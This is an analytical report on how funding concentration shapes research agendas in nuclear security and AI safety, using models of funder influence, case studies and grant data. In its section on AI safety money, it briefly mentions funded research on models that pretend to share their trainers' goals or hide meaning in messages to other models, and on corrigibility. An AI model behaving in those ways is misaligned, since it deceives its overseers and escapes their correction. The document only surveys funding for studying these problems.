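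A company then paid for extra trials by researchers whose methods overstated the drug's success by more than three percentage points. This made the group less likely to settle on the better option, and larger payments reduced its chances further. The company had no such effect when all the researchers used the same methods, because it had nobody to favour.

*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (2018) points out that industry can select among research questions in the same way, and that the researchers it funds need not use bad methods. Suppose half of a field studies how to keep nuclear deterrence stable, the other half studies how countries could do without it, and a funder supports only the work on stability. The researchers doing that work become twice as productive and train twice as many successors, who go on to study the same question.

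| Generation | Ratio of stability researchers to others | Share studying stability |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| First successors | 2 to 1 | 67% |
| Second successors | 4 to 1 | 80% |
| Third successors | 8 to 1 | 89% |

Nobody in the example changes their mind or does careless work. The result depends on how much the money helps. If the funded researchers were only 20% more productive, their share would reach 63% after three generations instead of 89%. The example also assumes no other funder supports the rest of the field. If another foundation gave the same help to the researchers studying alternatives to deterrence, the field would stay evenly divided. This balancing effect of a second funder is the main reason to care about concentration even if a dominant funder never interferes with its grantees.

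A new funder may not restore the balance. Holman and Bruner added to their model a public agency that funded the most productive researchers, whatever their conclusions. This made the bias worse, because researchers with company money had produced more and so qualified for public money too. They also considered an agency that ignores company-funded trials when it judges applicants. In AI safety, a new foundation that chose grantees by their publications would probably back many of the people Coefficient had already supported.

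The comparison between drug companies and foundations has limits, because a drug company wants a particular answer, while a foundation may only want someone to study a question. It applies more directly to companies that fund research on their own products. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) argues that technology companies can influence academic work by selecting sympathetic researchers, and notes that industry-funded medical studies routinely report that treatments are more effective. Selecting sympathetic researchers would produce this pattern, but so would researchers adjusting their results to please a sponsor.

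Selection can also work against unusual research. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, simulated 100 laboratories. Half did safe projects that succeeded 80% of the time, and half did risky projects that failed more often but earned more credit when they worked. The most successful laboratories trained the next generation. Risky research did better than one might expect, because a few big successes produced many successors. But it did worse if students could not repeat their teacher's success, since a good safe project is easier to pass on than a brilliant idea.

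O'Connor cites an argument that research on existential risks needs especially innovative methods. Her model suggests that a funder who wants such methods can't rely on rewarding the people who succeed, because their students may not succeed. She presents the model mainly to show what could happen. Holman and Bruner also examine a real case, but neither model can show how strong the effect is in nuclear or AI research.

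### How easily money moves scientists

Established scientists do not seem to change subjects easily for money, so a funder has more need to select among them. Kyle Myers, an economist at Harvard, studied calls for proposals on particular topics from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. He compared each call with scientists' earlier work and looked at who applied. The amount of money on offer made some difference, but similarity to a scientist's past work mattered far more. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call's topic had roughly 100 times the effect on whether a scientist applied as being at the 80th percentile.

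An early version of Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, whose abstract Marginal Revolution reprinted in 2018, estimated how much funding it takes to change a scientist's research direction. A change of one standard deviation, which Myers considered small, took four times as much funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That version found that the costs and benefits of directing research were about equal. The 2020 version was more favourable, concluding that targeted calls might more than repay their extra cost because they attracted more productive scientists.

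Medical researchers who ignore one NIH call can usually apply for other NIH money, so they can be choosy. A philosopher with no other source of funds might change subjects for much less money, while a machine-learning researcher whom an AI company wants to hire might require more. Still, the study suggests that funders will find it cheaper to support people who are already interested, or to train new ones, than to convert established experts. This fits Open Philanthropy's doubts about how many scientists the Future of Life Institute's competition had persuaded to change subjects.

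The kind of grant can also affect what scientists study. *Off the beaten path* cites a finding by Azoulay and colleagues that Howard Hughes Medical Institute funding encouraged biomedical scientists to explore new lines of research. They later found that outsiders were more likely to enter a field and succeed there after one of its leading scientists died unexpectedly. Leading researchers can therefore make a field hard to enter, even if it has many funders.

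Two studies also suggest that small grants to many researchers produce more for the money than large grants to a few. Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared university researchers in three disciplines who had grants from the same Canadian agency. Those with more money tended to publish slightly more and receive slightly more citations, so each extra dollar usually bought less. *The effectiveness of Japanese public funding to generate emerging topics* found that life scientists with larger grants started more new topics, but that small grants produced more new topics for the same amount of money.

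Other researchers defend concentration. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that a small minority of scientists produce a large share of discoveries, that past performance predicts future performance fairly well, and that some work needs expensive shared equipment. According to *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants*, Hicks and Katz argue that funding should be more unequal because scientists' performance is so unequal.

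These arguments are about the number of recipients, and a single funder could make thousands of small grants. The evidence for small grants therefore supports changing how Coefficient spends its money at least as much as it supports creating a rival funder. Coefficient's grants are large, though many go to organisations that employ several researchers or make smaller grants themselves.

### The case for several large funders

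Lewars, who advises donors professionally, compares Coefficient's position to a monopsony, a market with only one buyer. He argues that the number of funders matters less than whether another funder could become a grantee's main supporter if the current one left. By this test, a field with many small donors may still be too concentrated. Lewars writes that Coefficient gives at least ten times as much to AI safety as almost any other funder. That was true of most other funders in 2025, but Longview's expected total for 2026 is about a third of Coefficient's.

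His first concern is dependence. An organisation's survival can depend on one programme officer's judgement, and its leaders know this. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked, "what will Coefficient Giving think of that?" A group can adjust its plans this way without any instruction from its funder. The think tank analysts whom Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed described something similar, though they were thinking of governments and arms makers.

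Lewars also argues that even excellent programme officers make mistakes, and that people in separate organisations are less likely to make the same mistake than people in one office. Other groups tend to follow a dominant funder's assessments, so its errors spread. A field with one main funder also has a single point of failure, and even the collapse of FTX, a much smaller source of money, did a lot of damage.

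A single organisation may also be poorly suited to making grants of very different sizes. A new group asking for $100,000 may need an answer before its money runs out, while a $100 million grant deserves months of investigation. Lewars imagines small funders backing new projects, medium-sized ones helping them grow, and the largest supporting those that succeed.

Toma also warns that in nuclear funding, a foundation that is an organisation's only funder may keep it alive for years without giving it enough to do its work properly, because the foundation's staff are attached to it or worried about their own reputation. A second funder might give the organisation enough to succeed, or its refusal might show that the organisation should close.

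### The case for one expert funder

A large funder can afford specialists. Coefficient has about 70 people working on AI safety, compared with 13 at Longview and two at the OpenAI Foundation. Expected grants for 2026 come to about $14 million per person at Coefficient and $125 million per person at the OpenAI Foundation. Two people can't examine $250 million of grants as carefully as a larger team could, unless they rely heavily on outside advisers or give to a few big recipients.

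New funders would also have to hire from a small pool. Lewars accepts that they might poach staff from existing organisations and that their grants would probably be worse at first. If the new funders all hired people with the same training and views, they would add little variety. Lewars's answer, that about 260,000 aid workers have recently lost their jobs, suits global health better than AI safety, because few of those workers are likely to know how to judge a proposal on monitoring AI systems.

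When a field has several funders, they must also avoid paying for the same work twice. They can coordinate without merging, as nuclear funders have done by sharing information through a working group for decades. In 2022, Toma wondered whether they would use the group to divide up the work, for example by moving to a more neglected strategy when a new funder took up one of theirs.

The unilateralist's curse is a more serious objection to having several funders. When each can act alone, the most optimistic one decides whether a harmful project goes ahead. In AI safety, such a project might produce a method that makes models more capable or helps attackers, and nobody could take the method back once it was public.

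Suppose funders judge projects independently, and each rejects 30% of good projects and approves 5% of harmful ones.

| Number of funders | Chance that all refuse a good project | Chance that at least one backs a harmful project |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5% |
| 2 | 9% | 10% |
| 3 | 3% | 14% |
| 15 | almost 0% | 54% |

The percentages are invented, but the pattern is fairly general. With two or three funders, most good projects that one funder wrongly rejects can get money from another. Adding another dozen helps few more good projects but makes it much easier for harmful ones to find money. If a harmful project could do far more damage than a good one could prevent, even adding a second funder might be a mistake.

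Lewars takes this objection seriously, and argues that it supports having a few large professional funders rather than one. He expects the new AI fortunes to create fewer than fifteen funders of comparable size. They could consult each other before acting, whereas a single funder that is too optimistic has no one of its own size to dissuade it from a mistake. Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI may be an example, since critics objected but no funder of similar size was closely involved.

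Comparing notes also has a drawback, because funders who always agree beforehand will make the same mistakes, as a single organisation would. The philosophers who described the curse proposed that people who could each cause harm alone should sometimes defer to the group. Funders could defer only on projects that might be dangerous, and decide separately on everything else. A study of labour law or a history of arms control inspections is unlikely to cause a disaster, so an unusually optimistic funder would at worst waste some money on it.

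Coefficient's own estimates lend some support to Lewars's proposal. Coefficient tells outside donors that it can usually recommend AI safety grants two to five times as cost-effective as the least valuable ones Good Ventures funds. It wants more donors, so it has some incentive to give a high figure. But if one large funder could pay for everything worthwhile, outside donors would find few good opportunities, and some grantees can't take all their money from Good Ventures without losing credibility. Another funder could help these groups even if its staff agreed with Coefficient's staff about nearly everything.

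## Which questions went unstudied in each field

A list of questions that nobody funded is weak evidence of blind spots, because every funder turns down proposals and some of the questions were bad or impossible to answer. An unfunded question is a blind spot only if it meets three conditions. Researchers must have been able to ask it with the knowledge and tools of the time. Qualified people must have wanted to study it and lacked the money. And the question must have proved to matter, either because the danger was real or because governments would have planned differently had they known the danger was not real.

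Lack of money is the hardest of these explanations to check. Foundations rarely publish the proposals they reject, and researchers who expect a rejection don't apply. A list of rejected proposals would not show the self-censorship that the think tank analysts admitted to.

### Nuclear winter

Nuclear winter is the theory that smoke from burning cities could rise into the stratosphere, block sunlight and cool the Earth enough to ruin harvests far from the war. In 1975 the US National Academy of Sciences examined the worldwide effects of a large nuclear war, including dust and damage to the ozone layer, but overlooked the smoke. The chemists Paul Crutzen and John Birks drew attention to it in 1982, in an article for a Swedish environmental journal.

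Nuclear strategists had little reason to study how smoke from burning cities might affect the climate. Around 1960, they were concerned with how many missiles would survive a first strike, and smoke did not change that number. War planners also measured damage mainly by blast, because fire damage depended on the weather and on what there was to burn. The Ford Foundation's 1973 programme was meant to renew the field's existing doctrines, so its fellows had little reason to talk to people who studied how volcanoes affect the climate.

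Philanthropy had little to do with the first detailed calculations of nuclear winter. Three of the five scientists who wrote the main 1983 paper worked at a NASA research centre, where they had studied dust from volcanoes and on Mars. A fourth was Carl Sagan of Cornell. Foundations helped more with publicity. The Kendall Foundation and the Rockefeller Family Fund, among others, backed the Washington conference where the scientists presented their results. The US government then paid for several years of follow-up research. Interest faded after newer models produced milder cooling and the Cold War ended.

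Alan Robock of Rutgers University and Brian Toon, who co-wrote the 1983 paper, returned to the subject in the mid-2000s with better climate models. According to a GiveWell review of nuclear security from about 2015, researchers calculated how much smoke would reach the stratosphere if 100 weapons hit cities in India and Pakistan, fed the smoke into a climate model, and fed the resulting weather into a model of crop growth. One paper estimated that the average person in China would eat 10% fewer calories.

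GiveWell's staff noticed that few researchers had studied what would happen to people after a nuclear winter caused harvests to fail, though the staff had not explored nuclear winter thoroughly. Some scholars warned that up to a billion people might starve. The staff thought this estimate was too high, because China had large food reserves, higher prices would encourage farmers to grow more, and people could eat crops that normally feed animals.

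Open Philanthropy later funded work on that question. A Founders Pledge list of grants shows that Rutgers received $2,982,206 in 2017 and $3 million in 2020, plus two $1 million entries that may be instalments of the same grants. Open Philanthropy also gave Penn State about $3.2 million to study how people could produce food after a catastrophe that dimmed the sun. The Future of Life Institute invited proposals on the consequences of nuclear war, and Congress ordered a study from the National Academies, which published it in 2025.

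The neglect before 1982 does not meet the test for a blind spot, because there is no sign that scientists asked for money to study the smoke and were refused. The years from the late 1980s to 2017 fit better. Researchers could have studied the effects on food throughout that time, and their tools kept improving. Robock and Toon restarted the climate work without support from a large foundation, but research on the human consequences grew much faster once Open Philanthropy funded it.

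Researchers still disagree about whether the question mattered. Scientists at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, calculated that much less smoke would reach the stratosphere, and the two groups have criticised each other's work in journals. Founders Pledge calls the models "controversial and highly politicized". However, the possible outcomes range from mild cooling to a famine that kills more people than the war, so a better estimate would be valuable whichever group is right. It also helps that the two groups have different sponsors.

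### After the first detonation

Christian Ruhl, a researcher at Founders Pledge, identified a wider gap in 2023. He divided nuclear work into efforts that apply before the first weapon explodes and efforts that apply after. Disarmament, non-proliferation and most arms control aim to prevent that explosion. Much less work deals with how to contain or end a small nuclear war, or how to protect and feed the survivors.

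Ruhl bases his case for this later work partly on the size of the possible losses. If a nuclear terrorist attack killed 100,000 people and an all-out war killed a billion, preventing the war would be worth 10,000 times as much, other things being equal. Most of the harm from nuclear weapons would therefore come from the largest wars, some of which might start small. He also argues that nobody knows which preventive measures work, so a donor should also fund something that helps if they all fail.

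Ruhl searched a database of peace and security grants for nuclear projects of this kind and found that, even counting doubtful cases, they received at most one thirtieth of the money. James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace told Ruhl he would be surprised if the share was even that high. But the grants Ruhl lists, which run from 2015 to 2022, total between $14 million and $17 million, or about $2 million a year. That is about 4%, or one twenty-fifth, of the $47 million a year that Toma estimates for the whole field. One thirtieth is therefore better read as a rough estimate than as an upper limit.

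About four fifths of the money for clear cases on the list came from Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. Carnegie and MacArthur, the field's two largest funders for most of that time, had one clear case each, worth $400,000 and $600,000. In this instance, a donor from outside the field paid for work that the established foundations had mostly not funded.

This new money may not last, because donors who worry about global catastrophes increasingly prefer AI. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* (2025) estimates that the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave about $29 million of its $34 million to AI that year. Catastrophic risks outside AI and biology received about $161,000, or 0.5%. The analyst's impression is that nuclear war once had a larger share, though he did not study earlier years as closely.

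For decades, researchers could have studied how to limit a nuclear war and protect civilians during one. Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control already covered limiting a war. In the mid-1960s Steuart Pittman, the Pentagon official responsible for civil defence, suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange technical advice on protecting civilians.

Researchers and foundations may not have wanted to study how to control a nuclear war or protect civilians during one. Acton told Ruhl that people on the left avoid the subject because evidence that a nuclear war could be controlled might justify new low-yield weapons, while people on the right fear looking like Dr. Strangelove, the mad strategist in Kubrick's film. Foundation boards may also associate civil defence with Cold War hawks such as Herman Kahn of RAND. Ruhl says such reluctance could sustain itself, because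 analysts don't apply for grants they assume no foundation will give, and programme officers who see no good proposals conclude that nobody wants to do the work.

Some funders may have had a sound reason to refuse to support research on how to keep people alive in a nuclear war. If leaders believe that their country could survive one, they may take more risks in a crisis. Ruhl accepts that the concern is valid, but replies that wars can also start by accident, and that researchers could study whether such work makes war more likely. He also points out that the US military command responsible for nuclear weapons already plans for what happens if deterrence fails. Its officers study how to achieve American objectives, and much of their work is secret, so they can't replace outside researchers who ask how to keep the most people alive.

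A reader of Founders Pledge's *Philanthropy to the Right of Boom* objected that past spending is a poor guide, since far more money would arrive after a nuclear weapon had exploded, when people would know more about the war they were in. This is a good argument for delaying some relief work, but a much weaker one for delaying research on how to stop a war from growing, because leaders might have only hours to use the results. On balance, foundations and grantees seem to share responsibility for overlooking this research.

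GiveWell saw different gaps in about 2015 and thought the largest was policy work outside the United States. The people it interviewed generally considered South Asia the most likely place for a nuclear war, and American scholars had written a lot about it, but American foundations funded very little research by people living in other countries. GiveWell suggested a nuclear policy centre in Pakistan. It also acknowledged that a foundation without local staff would struggle to find good grantees there or check their work, so the gap had a practical cause as well as a lack of interest.

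### What AI safety money pays for

In October 2024 an online post, *Brief analysis of OP Technical AI Safety Funding*, sorted Open Philanthropy's public grants by subject. It found that the foundation had granted $28 million for technical AI safety so far that year, 68% of it for evaluations and benchmarks. Grants for other technical safety work had fallen from $62.1 million in 2022 to $43.4 million in 2023, and the analyst projected $10.8 million for 2024. He worried that evaluations would show when dangerous systems had arrived without stopping anyone from building them.

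The analysis is a weak guide to what Open Philanthropy wanted in the long run. Most of the evaluation money came from one call for proposals on benchmarks, and the analyst usually classified grants by their names alone. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the funder's 2024 commitments at $168 million. That total also covers security and field-building, but it is six times the analysis's figure, so many grants were probably missing from the list or classified as something else.

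The $40 million call of February 2025 was much broader. Coefficient Giving marked eight of its 21 research areas as favourites. Most of the eight involved experiments on existing kinds of model, such as testing whether a model pretends to share its trainers' goals or hides meaning in messages to other models. Coefficient Giving set a higher bar for three areas, which its staff encouraged applicants to avoid if they had a choice: designs for more transparent models, conceptual work on the risks, and entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence.

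In the call, the staff acknowledged an "important and salient possibility" that no existing approach would be enough for superintelligent systems. A high bar can still be reasonable, because it is hard to judge a new theory that nobody can test. But the staff also admitted that their list was biased towards areas their grant evaluators knew. An evaluator who has spent years running experiments may find it easier to recognise a good experiment than a good theory, regardless of which has more merit.

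By September 2026 the largest grants that Coefficient had described covered a wider range:

| Recipient | Subject | Grant |
|---|---|---|
| Resolution | Rigorous alignment research | $160 million |
| Redwood Research | Keeping AI systems under control | More than $70 million over two years |
| Epoch AI | Data and benchmarks on AI progress | $68 million over three years |
| Institute led by Jacob Tsimerman | Encouraging top mathematicians to work on AI safety | $10 million to start |

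There is no reliable breakdown of grants by subject for 2025 or 2026. According to Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), Coefficient's public database leaves out the grants to Resolution, Redwood and Tsimerman, which include the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has ever made. These grants total at least $240 million, compared with about $287 million in listed grants for 2026 from the two funds that pay for most of the AI work. Manifund's own database, Trace, covers many more funders, but Manifund warns that AI produced most of its subject labels and that some may be wrong.

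*A Genealogy of AI Safety* (2026) contains the most detailed attempt to compare funding with research output. It records $763.6 million in individual grants up to June 2026, including $326.1 million for field-building and $96.7 million for evaluations. Much of the evaluation money came from governments, including Canada's ($36.5 million) and Australia's ($19.7 million).

These totals are also incomplete. The dataset includes only $1.5 million for evaluations from Open Philanthropy, but 68% of $28 million is about $19 million in 2024 alone. Its conclusion that government money overtook philanthropy in about 2023 is also unsupported, because the government programmes it lists total about $339 million over all years, slightly less than the $351 million that Coefficient committed in 2025.

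### The welfare of AI systems

AI welfare researchers study whether AI systems could have experiences or interests that matter morally, and how people should treat them if so. In 2024, Good Ventures withdrew from several topics, including AI welfare, to concentrate on fewer subjects. Open Philanthropy's staff then had to look for another donor if they still wanted to support the work.

Other donors, including Macroscopic, did support research on digital minds, and Longview has a private fund for it. Neither funder appears to publish how much it spends on this research. Macroscopic finds most of its grantees itself and does not reply to most proposals, so a philosopher without contacts may still have trouble getting support.

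Philosophers have long asked whether machines could be conscious, so the question was available to study. Researchers were short of money for a time after the largest donor left, but other donors kept the shortage from lasting. Nobody yet knows whether the delay mattered. It did little harm if AI systems have no experiences, but if some do, companies made important choices about how to build and use them with little outside research.

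AI companies may pay for research on model welfare, as Anthropic did when it started a programme on the welfare of its own models in 2025. But a finding that a model deserves protection could limit how a company sells it, so independent donors matter more here than in areas where a company would profit from every useful result.

### Theories of alignment

The mathematics of idealised agents was central to the field when MIRI was one of its few institutions. By 2024 it had become marginal, and that year MIRI turned from technical research to public communication and policy. Donors had lost interest in work so remote from actual AI systems. But this can't fully explain the change, because MIRI's leaders had also come to doubt that technical research would succeed in time, and Open Philanthropy had funded MIRI for years despite having reservations.

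Theorists outside MIRI found other money, often in small amounts. According to Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026), four people with budgets to give away provided $143,000 in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a group that uses mathematics to study how neural networks develop during training. Timaeus later merged with Resolution, the recipient of Coefficient's $160 million grant. Manifund runs the regranting programme and chose this example because it succeeded. Still, the case illustrates how small donors can test an idea before the largest funder is ready to support it.

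Funding for theory returned fairly suddenly. Coefficient made its grant to Resolution about a year after UK AISI launched the Alignment Project, and it approved the money for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after the first conversation. The high bar of 2025 was therefore not a lasting refusal.

Some questions remain poorly funded, such as corrigibility, the problem of building an AI system that lets people correct it or switch it off even when doing so would prevent it from achieving its goal. A fund set up for this research received more than 100 applications in its first round and awarded eight of them a total of $132,000, an average of about $16,500. Reviewers may have had good reasons to reject most of the others. But if theories of alignment prove necessary, relying on such small grants for years will look like a serious mistake.

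### Slowing or restricting AI

Research on restricting AI might examine how inspectors could detect a secret training run, or which computer chips a treaty should cover. *Announcing Open Philanthropy's AI governance and policy RFP* did not rule out such work, but its selection criteria included a project's risks and the applicant's explanation of how the project would have an effect. Reviewers who thought governments would never agree to slow AI development could therefore reject a well-designed study even if they had no objection to its question.

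Jaan Tallinn is the main alternative source of funding. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $63.1 million in its main 2026 round, more than twice the highest amount it had estimated, though only part of this concerns limits on AI. Tallinn provided $34.1 million and Dustin Moskovitz $29 million. The fund also offers a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between leading AI laboratories. Astralis, a European foundation that refuses money from major AI companies and their employees, supports international cooperation on AI safety and planned to give about $100 million in 2026.

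The process still left some applicants without money. The organisation that runs the rounds said it had not forwarded some grants its evaluators recommended, and that the process had caused confusion and a backlash. It now asks outside groups for their opinions on disputed grants, but they have no veto. It also avoids supporting work that would foreseeably "inflame and coarsen" public debate about AI. This rule is more likely to affect campaigners than researchers, but a researcher who calls for a halt may not know in advance whether it will apply to them.

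Research on restricting AI had a committed donor for longer than research on AI welfare did, and a government could use its results sooner than those of alignment theory. But some of the most obvious institutions to support it have reasons not to. AI companies would bear the costs of any limits, and a think tank that wants to advise an administration opposed to regulation may prefer a safer topic.

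### Present harms and other disciplines

Some critics think these comparisons start from too narrow a list. In *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued that technical work alone cannot make AI safe, because safety also depends on the institutions and people around a system. They objected to letting a small group of technologists decide which harms count. Their approach would involve more computer scientists, as well as sociologists, lawyers and the people AI systems already affect.

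In a related 2024 article in *First Monday*, Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues described AI safety as an epistemic community, the term Adler had applied to arms controllers, and traced it to effective altruism and the study of human extinction. They argued that its online forums, career advice, forecasts, research and prize competitions reinforce one another. A student might meet the ideas on a forum, take advice from people who share them, win a prize for work on an approved problem and later help judge other applicants. This resembles the selection model, in which a field can narrow without anyone changing their mind.

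Funders have responded mainly by dividing the work, leaving present harms to other donors, such as those behind Humanity AI. By the three-part test, bias in hiring software was never a blind spot of AI research as a whole, because many scholars outside AI safety studied it. The critics have a stronger case about questions that fall between the two groups. For example, if hospitals and public offices come to depend on a few companies' systems, a government may be unable to switch those systems off in an emergency. A specialist in public administration could study this, but might not think a call for AI safety proposals applies to them.

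Some newer funders have noticed such questions. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million over three to seven years to a fund whose subjects include the concentration of power and AI's gradual effects on human development and social behaviour. The sum is small compared with Coefficient's budget, but large for the disciplines that study these subjects.

Publication counts do not settle the dispute. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* found 351 distinct safety papers in 2021 and 3,813 in 2025, but it does not separate research on present harms from research on future ones. It also reports that philosophical and strategic work fell from 67% of recorded events before 2014 to 6% after 2023. The earlier figure comes from only nine events, and the recent period had far more events of every kind. A better test would examine how often AI safety researchers cite people from other disciplines and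 write papers with them, and whether recipients of particular grants do so less often than their colleagues.

Universities, rather than a lack of money, sometimes kept other disciplines out. The philosophers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute received a large grant from Open Philanthropy in 2018, but the philosophy faculty froze the institute's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and Oxford closed it in April 2024.

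### When companies pay

Philanthropic totals can also make a well-studied subject look neglected. The *Genealogy* found only about $1 million in grants specifically for interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model, but its count of papers on the subject rose from 69 in 2021 to 657 in 2025. This is largely because companies do the research themselves. Anthropic has published many of the best-known results, and investors put $50 million into Goodfire, an interpretability company. Donors who left the subject to companies were not necessarily overlooking it.

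Similarly, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, began partly as safety research and became a standard way to train commercial models. By the *Genealogy*'s count, annual papers on it and closely related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Investors have also put money into firms that protect AI systems from attack, including $108.5 million into Protect AI. Work on these subjects has paying customers, so it can grow without a foundation's support.

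The chip maker Nvidia promised British researchers computing worth $250 million over five years, or about $50 million a year, for work on the safety and security of AI agents. This mostly helps researchers who run experiments. A lawyer studying liability or a mathematician working on corrigibility has much less use for it. Company support can therefore widen the gap in resources between experimental and other research, even if philanthropists divide their own money evenly.

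Companies can leave a subject as abruptly as foundations do. In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team to work on aligning superintelligent systems and promised the team 20% of the company's computing power over four years. It disbanded the team in May 2024 after the two leaders left. The work required access to OpenAI's models as well as money, so no foundation could have taken it over just by funding it. Researchers at other institutions did continue parts of it.
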